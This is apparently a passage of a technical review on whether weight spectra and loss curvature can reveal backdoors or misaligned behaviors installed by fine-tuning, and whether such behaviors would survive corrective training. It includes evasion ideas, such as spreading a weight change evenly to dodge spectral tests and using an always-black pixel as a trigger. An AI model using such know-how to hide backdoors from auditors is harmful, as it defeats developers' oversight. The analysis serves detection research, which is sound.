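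In terms of $\beta$, the threshold is $\sigma (pq)^{1/4}$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix this is $64\sigma$, half the largest singular value of the noise alone, $128\sigma$. A pattern in a matrix of this size can therefore become visible when its energy, the sum of its squared entries, is only 1/4,096 of the noise's energy.

But a pattern too weak to show in the spectrum can still dominate the matrix's output along one direction when the input matches it. Let $\beta$ be $60\sigma$, just under the threshold. When the input is $b$, the pattern adds $60\sigma$ to the output along $a$, while the noise typically adds about $\sigma$ there. If $b$ encoded a trigger and later layers used the component along $a$, the backdoor could work reliably even though this matrix's spectrum looked random.

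The threshold also does not depend on how many weights the pattern uses. In the square matrix, adding $\sigma/64$ to every weight gives $\beta = 64\sigma$, and so does adding $6.4\sigma$ to each weight in a single 10-by-10 block. Both patterns reach the threshold, although the first covers 16.8 million weights and the second covers 100. Determining whether an outlier is localized therefore requires examining its singular vectors.

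*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) follows this transition during training. The paper solves the case of a linear network learning a rank-one target, where each gradient step shrinks the initial noise and strengthens the signal. Its formulas imply that, for a square matrix with an initial variance parameter of 1, the outlier appears only once the weights have moved halfway to the target. With a step size of 0.01, this takes about 69 steps, and the loss has by then fallen by three quarters. If the step size is too large, the bulk expands and the signal can stay inside it.

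### Image classifiers look mostly random

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) applied these tests to eight trained image classifiers. Five were small networks (four fully connected and one convolutional) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The other three were the published ImageNet models AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19.

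The gaps between singular values matched the Wigner surmise in all 22 layers tested, with no p-value below 0.16. In the 512-by-512 layer examined most closely, the bulk of the spectrum kept nearly its initial shape, and a few larger singular values appeared beyond it. The entries of most singular vectors with small and medium singular values fit the Porter–Thomas distribution, but the entries of those with the largest values did not. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) also rose among the largest values.

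There were exceptions among the vectors with the smallest singular values. Those in a convolutional layer also failed the test, although the matrix had a rank of only 300, so the statistics were poor. Those in a fully connected network trained in the "rich" regime, where the weights move far from their starting values, failed too.

One experiment by Thamm and colleagues casts doubt on the generality of their conclusion that most of the weight matrix contains no relevant information. They trained a network in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move, and its second layer passed every test for randomness across the whole spectrum. Yet when they restored that layer's initial weights, the network's accuracy dropped from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. Training had made useful changes to the layer that the spectrum did not reveal, because they were small compared with the initial noise.

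Thamm and colleagues did find those changes by subtracting the initial weights from the final ones. The difference had a random bulk plus a few large, informative singular values. They also point out a harder case, in which a network can learn to perfectly imitate another network whose weights are random without showing any deviation from random matrix theory.

An unwanted behavior could go undetected in the same way. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so what it added is hard to detect in the spectrum of the fine-tuned matrix.

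### Does the bulk have an edge at all?

Counting outliers assumes that the bulk has an edge. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, argues that this holds only for smaller or older networks. It argues that the spectra of large modern networks have a heavy tail, with density falling roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, and no clear scale separating signal from noise. This matters for localization because random matrices with heavy-tailed entries tend to have localized eigenvectors at the extremes of their spectra. If trained networks had weight matrices of this kind, localized directions would be common.

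Thamm and colleagues tested the power law in eight layers and rejected it in six. In one of the six, a layer of VGG19, a pure power law narrowly passed the first test, but a truncated power law, which eventually falls off exponentially, fitted better. They accept that the tails are heavy, but they object to describing them by a single exponent and to inferring that trained matrices belong to the heavy-tailed random family.

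The two sides now disagree less. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) proposes a family of spectra for trained weight matrices with exponentially truncated tails. The family reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur law when a parameter $\kappa$ is infinite, and the tail gets heavier as $\kappa$ falls. This doesn't require any individual weight to be unusually large, which matches the paper's observation that the spectra of modern weight matrices are heavy-tailed but their entries aren't.

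In their account, one source of heavy tails is eigenvectors that are less random than those of an unstructured matrix. Such eigenvectors need not be localized. Diagonal matrices have $\kappa = 0$, and each of their eigenvectors has only one nonzero coordinate. Matrices whose eigenvectors are products of two smaller sets of vectors can have a $\kappa$ of about 2 at any size, and those eigenvectors may spread over every coordinate. Both structures give heavy tails, so a heavy tail alone doesn't show whether the eigenvectors are localized.

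*From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the tail from training itself. It models stochastic gradient descent as a random process in which the squared singular values repel one another, and obtains a bulk with a power-law tail.

There is also evidence that the overall shape of the spectrum tracks how good a model is. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) computed a score from the singular values of the final layer alone, with lower scores predicting better models. Its correlation with test accuracy was −0.71 across ImageNet classifiers, −0.66 across the Pythia language models and −0.77 across the Qwen3.5 models. The score failed for vision transformers and for models that used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer. It is much less useful for finding a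 hidden behavior than for judging general quality, because a well-made backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

### Small singular values in language models

In language models, learning seems to affect some of the smallest singular values as well as the largest, whereas in the image classifiers it seemed to show up mostly in the largest. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The query matrices, which help attention heads select the positions they read from, had large outliers, while the attention-output matrices stayed close to the law. Several feed-forward matrices had outliers above and below the bulk.

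To find out whether these outliers reflect the data, Staats and colleagues recorded the inputs to each matrix while the model processed ordinary text. They computed the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance, the directions along which the inputs vary, and found the one that best matched each right singular vector. In a BERT matrix with 768 inputs, the best matches exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, whereas unrelated random vectors would reach only a little over 0.1. The matches were much weaker inside the bulk.

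A plausible reason is that a network can also learn to filter out particular input directions. A matrix does this by multiplying a direction by almost zero, which a tall random matrix would not do by chance.

In Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to match the data within the first 1,000 updates, but in one feed-forward matrix, those with the smallest values began to do so only late in pretraining.

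Deleting the small singular values seemed to have little effect before the models were fine-tuned for a task, but deleting them after fine-tuning significantly worsened performance. Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning refines a model mainly in this part of the spectrum. They suggest that deleting small singular values after alignment training could damage a model's alignment. Compression methods routinely delete such values. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025), for example, studies how well random matrix theory sets the cutoff below which a method discards singular values as noise.

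It would be tempting to conclude that small singular values are where sheltered behaviors live. These directions are inconspicuous, and they can matter. But a small singular value doesn't make a direction hard to train. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix $W$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the singular value $\sigma_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_k} = u_k^\top G\, v_k ,$$

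and $\sigma_k$ does not appear as a factor. A direction with a singular value of 0.01 can have as large a gradient as one with a singular value of 10. What matters is whether the training inputs have a component along $v_k$ and whether the loss responds to changes along $u_k$. If fine-tuning really does most of its work among the small singular values, those directions are the opposite of sheltered. Measurements of where updates go, which later evidence covers, are a better guide than the spectrum.

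### Where the localized vectors lie

The data-aligned vectors in language models aren't necessarily localized, since a direction of high variance can involve every neuron. The clearest reports of localized vectors come from the top of the spectrum, where there is also a theoretical reason to expect them. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes a network in which one node has an unusually large diagonal entry. The matrix then has an eigenvalue outside the bulk, whose eigenvector is concentrated on that node.

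Prakash and Martin (2026) found something similar in a network trained for far too long (*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*). In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Prakash and Martin trained a small digit classifier on 1,000 images for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking.

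Prakash and Martin plotted the leading right singular vector of the first layer as an image, since it assigns a value to each pixel. The image looked like noise early in training, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and a handwritten 8 after the collapse. They interpret the digit shape as a memorized training example or prototype. The vector corresponds to the largest singular value, at the opposite end of the spectrum from the small values found in language models.

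Handwritten digits in this data set typically cover about 150 of the 784 pixels. A digit-shaped vector with even brightness would therefore have an effective size of about 150, compared with about 261 for a random vector with 784 entries. By the IPR, it would be only moderately more concentrated than noise, although its shape is obviously meaningful. If the corresponding left singular vector were spread evenly over all 200 hidden units, the resulting weight direction would cover about 30,000 of the layer's 156,800 weights.

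Prakash and Martin found localization in the strict sense with a second test. They shuffled the entries of each matrix at random, which destroys any pattern but keeps every individual weight. An outlier that remains after shuffling must come from the sizes of the weights, and they call it a correlation trap. The first layer had no traps at 100,000 or 1 million steps and an average of 7.5 at 10 million. With a weight decay of 0.01 throughout training, it had 2 traps at the end, and test accuracy declined only slightly.

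They prove that a single weight can cause a trap if its magnitude exceeds $\sigma(\sqrt{M}+\sqrt{N})$ in a layer with $M$ outputs and $N$ inputs. For the first layer, this bound is about $42\sigma$, or roughly 7 at the weights' initial spread of $\sigma \approx 0.165$. After the collapse, the layer contained a weight of −14.78. In the shuffled matrix, each of the two singular vectors of such an outlier would be concentrated almost entirely on one coordinate, so the direction would consist of nearly a single weight.

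Prakash and Martin also saw traps in a small transformer trained on modular addition, where average test accuracy fell from 97 to 68 percent. They report traps in OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters too, but the evidence that the traps harm those models is much weaker.

These experiments come closer than any other spectral result to linking a localized direction to a specific behavior, here misclassifying new images because of a memorized one. They don't show that the direction resists correction. The large weights grew during training, so gradients evidently reached them, and weight decay limited the number of traps.

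Theory gives little reason to expect strong localization at the bottom of the spectrum. *Phase transition for the bottom singular vector of rectangular random matrices* (Bao, Lee and Xu, 2026) studies matrices whose entries have power-law tails, where the chance of an entry larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is above 2, the singular vector with the smallest singular value involves a number of coordinates proportional to the matrix size $n$. When $\alpha$ is below 2, the number is at most of the order of $n/\log n$, which is about 490 for $n = 4{,}096$, ignoring constants. The corresponding transition for the top singular vector occurs at $\alpha = 4$, so tails with $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 can localize the top vector and leave the bottom one spread out. If Hodgkinson and colleagues are right that real weight entries are not heavy-tailed, neither transition applies to most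 trained matrices. Training could still create localized vectors at the bottom in some other way, and the exceptions that Thamm and colleagues found there leave that possibility open.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses "spectral localization" in an unrelated sense, to describe features of toy models that lie within a single eigenspace of $WW^\top$. Such a feature can still involve every weight in the matrix.

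### Reading an installed behavior from a weight change

A developer who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract the earlier set from the later one and examine the change, $\Delta W$, by itself. The pretrained weights would otherwise hide a small addition. In a self-published note, *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) asks whether the spectrum of $\Delta W$ could reveal that fine-tuning had installed a misaligned objective, without any examples of the model behaving badly.

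Gupta models $\Delta W$ as random noise plus $r$ planted patterns in perpendicular directions, with strengths $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$. The total energy of the patterns, in units of $p\sigma^2$, is $\tau = \sum_i \theta_i$. If the energy is spread equally, each pattern has strength $\tau/r$. The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold then requires $\tau/r > \sqrt{\gamma}$, so the change is visible only if

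$$r < r^\star = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\gamma}} .$$

A change of a given total energy produces outliers if it is concentrated in a few directions, but stays inside the bulk if it is spread over many. The limits for two common layer shapes are as follows.

| Layer | $\sqrt{\gamma}$ | $r^\star$ at $\tau = 4$ | $r^\star$ at $\tau = 16$ | $r^\star$ at total energy $65{,}536\,\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
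| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 11,008 × 4,096 | 0.61 | 6.6 | 26.2 | 9.8 |

At $\tau = 4$, an evenly spread change is visible up to rank 3 in the square layer and up to rank 6 in the rectangular layer. Even a change with $\tau = 16$ has only about 0.4 percent of the noise's energy in either layer.

Gupta infers from the two middle columns that the rectangular feed-forward layers tolerate a higher rank than the square layer, which would make patterns easier to find there. This inference depends on holding $\tau$ fixed, and $\tau$ is measured relative to the number of rows. The last column instead fixes the actual energy of the patterns and uses the same noise per weight in both layers. The rank limit is then the energy divided by $\sigma^2\sqrt{pq}$, and the square layer tolerates the higher rank. Which comparison is relevant depends on how fine-tuning distributes energy among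 layers.

High rank doesn't guarantee that a change will go undetected either, because even a change with hundreds of directions will produce an outlier if one of them has a large enough share of the energy. To avoid detection, an attacker who knew about the test would have to spread the change fairly evenly across its directions.

Gupta adds a significance test based on the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes how the largest eigenvalue of a pure noise matrix fluctuates. In a square layer with 4,096 rows, those fluctuations are on the order of $\sigma^2/256$. Just above the threshold, the outlier's distance from the bulk grows only as the square of the pattern's excess strength, so a pattern must exceed the threshold by roughly 1/16 for the test to detect it. A significant result shows only that the change has some structure. To connect that structure with misalignment, Gupta assumes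 that misaligned fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a few directions, while benign fine-tuning with the same energy spreads them out. Gupta presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and the mathematics doesn't establish it.

Reasonable evidence supports one half of the assumption. Gupta cites work in which a rank-one change to a model's weights caused broad misalignment. A change that causes misalignment can therefore have low rank, although training that can change every weight might find a more diffuse solution.

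The other half of the assumption, that ordinary learning is spread across many directions, looks doubtful. When Thamm and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from their lazily trained image classifier, they found large informative singular values in the difference. The network was trained from scratch, so fine-tuning may behave differently, but the result shows that ordinary learning can be concentrated. Many developers also fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which restrict the change in each matrix to a small chosen rank. Such a change has no random bulk, whether its purpose is benign or malicious. The near-full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning don't show that the change is spread out, because a full-rank matrix can still have most of its energy in a few directions.

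The decisive experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on benign data and one on misaligned data, match the energy of the two weight changes in each layer, and compare their spectra. If the benign changes also produced outliers, the test would flag ordinary fine-tuning as well as sabotage.

Khilar, by comparison, recovered trigger phrases from real fine-tuned models and looked for something more specific than an outlier, so weight differences can reveal at least some installed behaviors. Such a trace can remain in $\Delta W$ after the behavior is gone, so an auditor who finds one still has to test whether the behavior is active. To predict whether corrective fine-tuning could remove the behavior, the auditor would also need to measure gradients.

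## What loss curvature shows about rarely used behaviors

The Hessian depends on data, unlike the weight spectrum, so it can separate directions that affect the loss on most examples from those that affect it on only a few. One would expect to find a hidden behavior in the second group.

### A few outliers above a large bulk

The eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian usually form a large bulk near zero, with a few outliers far above it. According to Arjevani's review of the literature, researchers have reported this pattern since the late 1990s in many architectures and data sets. In classifiers, the number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes. Arjevani explains this by comparing the trained network with a nearby, more symmetric one. In a problem with $k$ classes, the symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and makes $k-1$ of the others equal. Returning to the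 original network breaks the symmetry, and the equal eigenvalues split into $k-1$ outliers.

*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the outliers to neural collapse, a state in which a network represents all the examples of a class almost identically. In a simplified model of such a network, the paper constructs the Hessian's eigenvectors from the average representation of each class. On this account, the outlier directions reflect what the examples of a class have in common. A trigger that appears in one image out of 10,000 hardly affects a class average, so a direction that matters only for the trigger would normally lie in the bulk.

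Sampling makes weak directions harder still to find. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, models a Hessian computed from a batch of $b$ examples as the true Hessian plus random noise that shrinks as the batch grows. In the simplest version, a true outlier $\theta$ appears in the batch at

$$\theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{4b\theta},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. This holds only while $\theta$ exceeds $\sigma/(2\sqrt{b})$. Below that threshold the direction disappears into the bulk, much as a weak pattern does in a weight matrix, and halving the threshold takes four times as many examples.

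Baskerville fitted a more flexible version of the formula to the five largest outliers of three image classifiers. It matched a residual network well at the start and end of training and VGG16 less well, and it failed for a small fully connected network after a single pass through the data. The formula is a rough guide at best. The model behind it assumes that the noise's eigenvectors spread over all the weights, so it can't help decide whether flat directions are localized.

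### No natural boundary between sharp and flat

The terms "bulk" and "outliers" suggest that a network has two kinds of direction. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) computed every eigenvalue of the loss Hessian for a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and carries a hidden state forward. The network has 64 hidden units and 4,611 weights, and it is trained to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. Their loss compares the network's outputs with those of the original trained network, so it measures changes in behavior rather than errors on the task.

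Across five trained copies, the spectrum had an effective dimension of about 23, meaning that the curvature was about as concentrated as if 23 directions shared it equally. It would be easy to conclude that the other 4,588 directions are flat. But the eigenvalues declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude without a gap, so the number of flat directions depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff, relative to the largest curvature | Directions below it | Share of all directions | Error left at the cutoff after 3,000 steps |
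|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,701 | 36.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 2,896 | 62.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.00001 | 3,684 | 79.9% | 94% |
| 0.0001 | 4,145 | 89.9% | 55% |
| 0.001 | 4,418 | 95.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 4,565 | 99.0% | practically none |

The counts come from Huang and colleagues. The last column applies the earlier quadratic model to an imagined corrective loss with this spectrum, under plain gradient descent at nearly the largest stable step size. It suggests a way to choose a cutoff, since survival depends on how far a given training run moves the weights. Huang and colleagues count a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature as flat in some experiments, yet 3,000 steps would remove almost all the error along it. At a ten-thousandth, about half would remain. A direction could therefore protect a behavior through a short run but not a long one.

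Huang and colleagues also tested how much the loss can change along a flat direction when it has a slope. In four networks that had finished training, they moved the weights for 300 steps along the flat direction in which the ordinary task loss rose fastest. Although the gradients were tiny, the task loss rose about tenfold. The slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much to each step's rise as the curvature did. So even near the end of training, gradient descent can still move the weights along directions where the task loss has low curvature.

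### Localized directions at the sharp end

The clearest measurements of localization in the Hessian come from Marjankowska and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each configuration ran for 100,000 steps from five random starting points. About every 100 steps, they computed the three sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian on the full data set, and for one run the 15 sharpest.

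In that run, all 15 eigenvectors localized under Adam about as strongly as the leading one, to roughly ten weights each. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), their inverse participation ratio (IPR) settled near 0.0001, which corresponds to about 10,000 weights. A random vector of the same length would have an IPR of about 0.00003, so the SGD eigenvectors were somewhat more concentrated than chance but far from localized. Sharpness-aware minimization, a variant of SGD designed to find flatter regions of the loss, gave similar results to plain SGD.

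The difference between the optimizers held across most batch sizes and learning rates, but not when every step used the whole data set. Adam also did not produce the rapid localization at small learning rates. Developers usually fine-tune with small learning rates, so fine-tuning alone may not produce these localized directions, although a model could inherit them from earlier training.

The localized directions were also unstable. Under Adam, the leading eigenvector kept turning until it differed from its earlier direction almost as much as the leading eigenvectors of two unrelated, untrained networks differ from each other. The IPR stayed high, so about ten weights dominated the sharpest direction at any moment, but probably not the same ten throughout. Under SGD, the direction partly stabilized.

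The top fifteen eigenvectors, out of about 100,000, are the sharpest directions in the network. Sheltering a behavior from fine-tuning requires directions that are both localized and flat, and these fifteen can't show whether any exist.

### Localized directions at the flat end

The evidence for localized flat directions comes from David Haink's master's thesis, *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, which reports high IPRs for the smallest eigenvalues. He measured them in one layer of 8,192 weights, in a network that classifies small photographs.

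Individual eigenvectors mean little at that end of the spectrum. As Marjankowska and colleagues note, when several eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal, any set of perpendicular vectors spanning the same space is an equally valid answer. Thousands of eigenvalues in the near-zero bulk may be this close together. Suppose a loss doesn't depend on 100 of the weights. For the same network, a program could return those weights one at a time, as 100 eigenvectors with an IPR of 1, or it could return 100 even mixtures of them with an IPR of 0.01. Computing how much of each weight's axis lies inside the flat space would be more informative. In this example, that share is 100 percent for all 100 weights, whichever eigenvectors the program returns.

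The loss can be perfectly flat with respect to individual weights. In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black in every image. If black is encoded as zero, the first-layer weights connected to those pixels have no effect on the loss and never receive a gradient. An attacker could use one of these pixels as a trigger, and later training on ordinary digits would leave the weights connected to it unchanged, apart from any weight decay. The sheltering hypothesis describes this geometry, but the geometry protects the backdoor only until the developer trains on images with that pixel lit.

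Haink also measured how eigenvectors divide among layers, using a digit classifier with 42,310 weights. For most small eigenvalues, the eigenvector lay predominantly in the first layer. A random vector would too, because the first layer holds 92.8 percent of the weights, the second 6 percent and the third 1.2 percent. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues lay more in the later layers than those layers' sizes would predict. Even if an eigenvector were concentrated in the first layer beyond what its size predicts, that would be localization by module, spread over some 39,000 weights.

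Another of Haink's experiments shows how little the flat directions contribute to ordinary performance. Starting from zero, Haink rebuilt the digit classifier's weights by adding their components along the Hessian eigenvectors, largest curvature first. Accuracy didn't start to improve until about the 2,000th eigenvector and reached its full value around the 2,500th. The components along the remaining 94 percent of directions could be set to zero without reducing accuracy. These components may be only random values left over from the start of training, or they may include behaviors that the test images almost never trigger, and overall accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities.

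### Estimating curvature in a language model

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) investigated this question using text memorized by OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. Memorized passages are a reasonable stand-in for rare behaviors because a specific input produces a specific output that is seldom needed for anything else.

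The exact Hessian is out of reach for a model of this size. A single feed-forward matrix of 11,008 by 4,096 has 45 million weights, and its part of the Hessian alone would have about $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues used Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), an older method developed to speed up training. For a weight matrix $W$, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text (about 20 million tokens in this study) and record the vector $a$ that enters $W$ at each position.
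2. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own predicted probabilities, treat it as the correct answer, and record the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the output of $W$.
3. Average over all positions to get two much smaller matrices, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$.
4. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.

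Each pair of eigenvectors defines a weight direction $u_i v_j^\top$, and its estimated curvature is the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$. High-curvature directions read from common input patterns and write to outputs that strongly affect the loss. For the example matrix, $A$ and $G$ together have about 138 million entries.

Step 4 uses the fact that the gradient for $W$ at one position is $g a^\top$, so its squared component along $u_i v_j^\top$ is $(u_i^\top g)^2 (v_j^\top a)^2$. The average of this squared component is the Fisher information along that direction. When the labels come from the model's own predictions, as in step 2, the Fisher information equals the average curvature of the cross-entropy loss. K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages, as if $a$ and $g$ were independent.

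That approximation is least accurate for rarely used behaviors. Suppose a trigger appears at a fraction $\pi$ of positions, and that $a$ has a component of size $\alpha$ along $v$ and $g$ has a component of size $\beta$ along $u$ only at those positions. The true curvature along $uv^\top$ is $\pi\alpha^2\beta^2$, but K-FAC gives $\pi^2\alpha^2\beta^2$. For a trigger at one position in 10,000, the estimate is 10,000 times too low. The underestimate may help a researcher look for rare behaviors at the bottom of the ranking, but it makes their directions appear flatter than they are.

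### Why memorized text ends up in flat directions

Earlier work had linked memorization with high curvature. If a network has memorized one example exactly, a small change to certain weights destroys the memory, so the loss on that example curves sharply. Merullo and colleagues argue that when the loss is averaged over a data set, the mechanisms that many examples share have higher curvature than memorization does. Each memorized example has its own sharp directions, so averaging dilutes their curvature, while shared mechanisms produce moderate curvature along the same directions across examples, so theirs remains.

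If each of 10,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along its own private direction and 1 along a direction common to all of them, the average curvature is 0.01 along each private direction and 1 along the common one. A private direction is therefore 100 times sharper than the common one for its own passage, but 100 times flatter on average. Averaging dilutes the curvature along the private directions. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling out, but contributions to this kind of curvature can't cancel because they are never negative.

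The model's confidence can also make the loss flat along a direction. If only two continuations are plausible and the model gives one probability $p$, the cross-entropy loss has curvature $p(1-p)$ with respect to the gap between their logits. This curvature is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0003 at $p = 0.9997$, the probability of the malicious continuation in the earlier example where it led by 8 logits. A passage or backdoor that the model reproduces with near certainty can therefore have low curvature even on the input that triggers it.

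To see whether real memorized text follows this pattern, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly directions respond to different inputs. Their activation ratio for a weight component $C$ is

$$\frac{\|C x_{\text{mem}}\|}{\|C x_{\text{clean}}\|},$$

where $x_{\text{mem}}$ is an activation from memorized text and $x_{\text{clean}}$ one from other text. In practice they used only the input directions $v_j$ for this test, sorted by curvature. At layer 22 of the model with 7 billion weights, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text. The sharpest tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to other text, and the bands in between fell in order. Sorting by singular values gave a less orderly pattern.

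These differences are modest, since the sharp directions also respond to memorized text and the flat ones to ordinary text. The separation was larger in image classifiers that Merullo and colleagues trained on deliberately mislabeled pictures. There, the sharpest tenth of directions in the last layer responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labeled images as to memorized ones. Stronger weight decay usually widened the separation.

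### Removing the low-curvature components

An activation ratio is only a correlation, so Merullo and colleagues also removed the flat directions and measured what the model could no longer do. They expressed each matrix in the K-FAC basis, with coefficients $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$, and ranked the pairs $(u_i, v_j)$ by $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the coefficients of the top pairs, which together accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the larger model.

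Merullo and colleagues did need examples of memorized text to choose those layers. They used half of a set of 1,000 memorized training passages and tested the edit on the other half. They also tested it on 512 famous quotations whose last eight tokens the model could reproduce exactly. They did not use the quotations to choose the edit.

| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
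|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Removing low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Removing small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 20 percent, which is a substantial increase. BalancedSubnet, an existing method for removing memorized text, trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on known memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. It damaged ordinary prediction slightly more than the curvature edit did, but the model could still recite most of the quotations. General damage alone therefore doesn't explain why recitation fell so much after the curvature edit.

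Exact recitation is a fragile measure. A model that got each token right 93 percent of the time, independently, would reproduce 48 tokens in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But the edited model usually made large errors. It reproduced only 8.8 percent of the training passages with at least 75 percent accuracy, and on average the edited output differed from the original by 70 percent of its length.

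The comparison with singular values supports the curvature explanation less well, because removing small singular values uses no gradients and worked about as well in the larger model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a trained matrix may put most of its sensitivity along the main input directions, in which case the two rankings would partly agree. In the model with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit did better, leaving 27.7 percent of quotations intact, compared with 39.6 percent after the singular-value edit. It also did better in the image classifier with mislabeled pictures. Both edits cut the share of memorized wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but the network gave the true label for 66.5 percent of those pictures after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9 percent after the other. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

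The edit to the larger language model did not affect all abilities equally:

| Ability | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the article: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
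| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's exactly, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell by a third, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection stayed level. The activation ratios roughly predicted which tasks the edit would harm more. Arithmetic problems, like memorized passages, used the flat directions relatively heavily, and logic problems did not.

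Factual recall offers the most direct evidence about rarity. Accuracy fell by 78 percent on the rarest kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive, but changed by a few points at most on common kinds, such as a country's largest city. The frequency ranking is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, but the trend is what one would expect if rarely used knowledge sits in directions where the loss is flat on average.

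Arithmetic is harder to fit into that account because it is not an obscure skill. Merullo and colleagues do not settle whether the model has memorized many individual sums or performs precise calculations along directions that little else uses. Low average curvature may be a sign of specialized machinery in general, of which memorized text is one example.

### What low curvature implies for fine-tuning

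In the experiment, removing directions that are flat on average disabled narrow behaviors and left broad abilities mostly intact, so narrow behaviors can depend on such directions. This makes one part of the sheltering hypothesis more plausible, because an unwanted behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances might well depend on such directions too.

K-FAC curvature is also more directly related to gradients than curvature usually is, because it approximates the Fisher information, which along a given direction is an average squared gradient. If this average is small over a broad sample of text, most examples have small gradients along the direction, at least for answers to which the model assigns high probability. Benign fine-tuning on similar text should therefore move the weights slowly along that direction under plain gradient descent. Adam could move them much faster, depending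 on how the direction is spread over individual weights.

Corrective fine-tuning can produce much larger gradients because it trains the model on answers to which the model assigns low probability. For the backdoor with a probability of 0.9997, the average squared gradient with respect to the logit gap is about 0.0003 when the labels come from the model's own predictions. When a corrective example supplies the normal continuation, it is about 0.9994, more than 3,000 times as large. The K-FAC estimate could therefore rank the backdoor's directions among the flattest in the network, even if it were computed only on triggered inputs, and those directions could still receive some of the largest gradients during corrective fine-tuning.

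BalancedSubnet shows how quickly this changes when the training data contain the behavior. It finds the weights to mask by following gradients on the memorized passages. After five passes through them, the larger model recited only 6 percent of the held-out training passages, so the relevant weights must have had usable gradients on that data. BalancedSubnet did much worse on the quotations, which were not in its training set. The curvature edit could suppress those without examples.

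Merullo and colleagues did not test whether any behavior survives later training. They planted no backdoors, and they did not fine-tune the unedited model to see which memories lasted longest. They warn that text suppressed by their edit may resurface after further tuning. In that case a behavior would return after its weights had been damaged, whereas a sheltered behavior survives because training never changes its weights. The suppression was incomplete even before any further tuning. Shifting the position of the prompts doubled the average length of exact recitation, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

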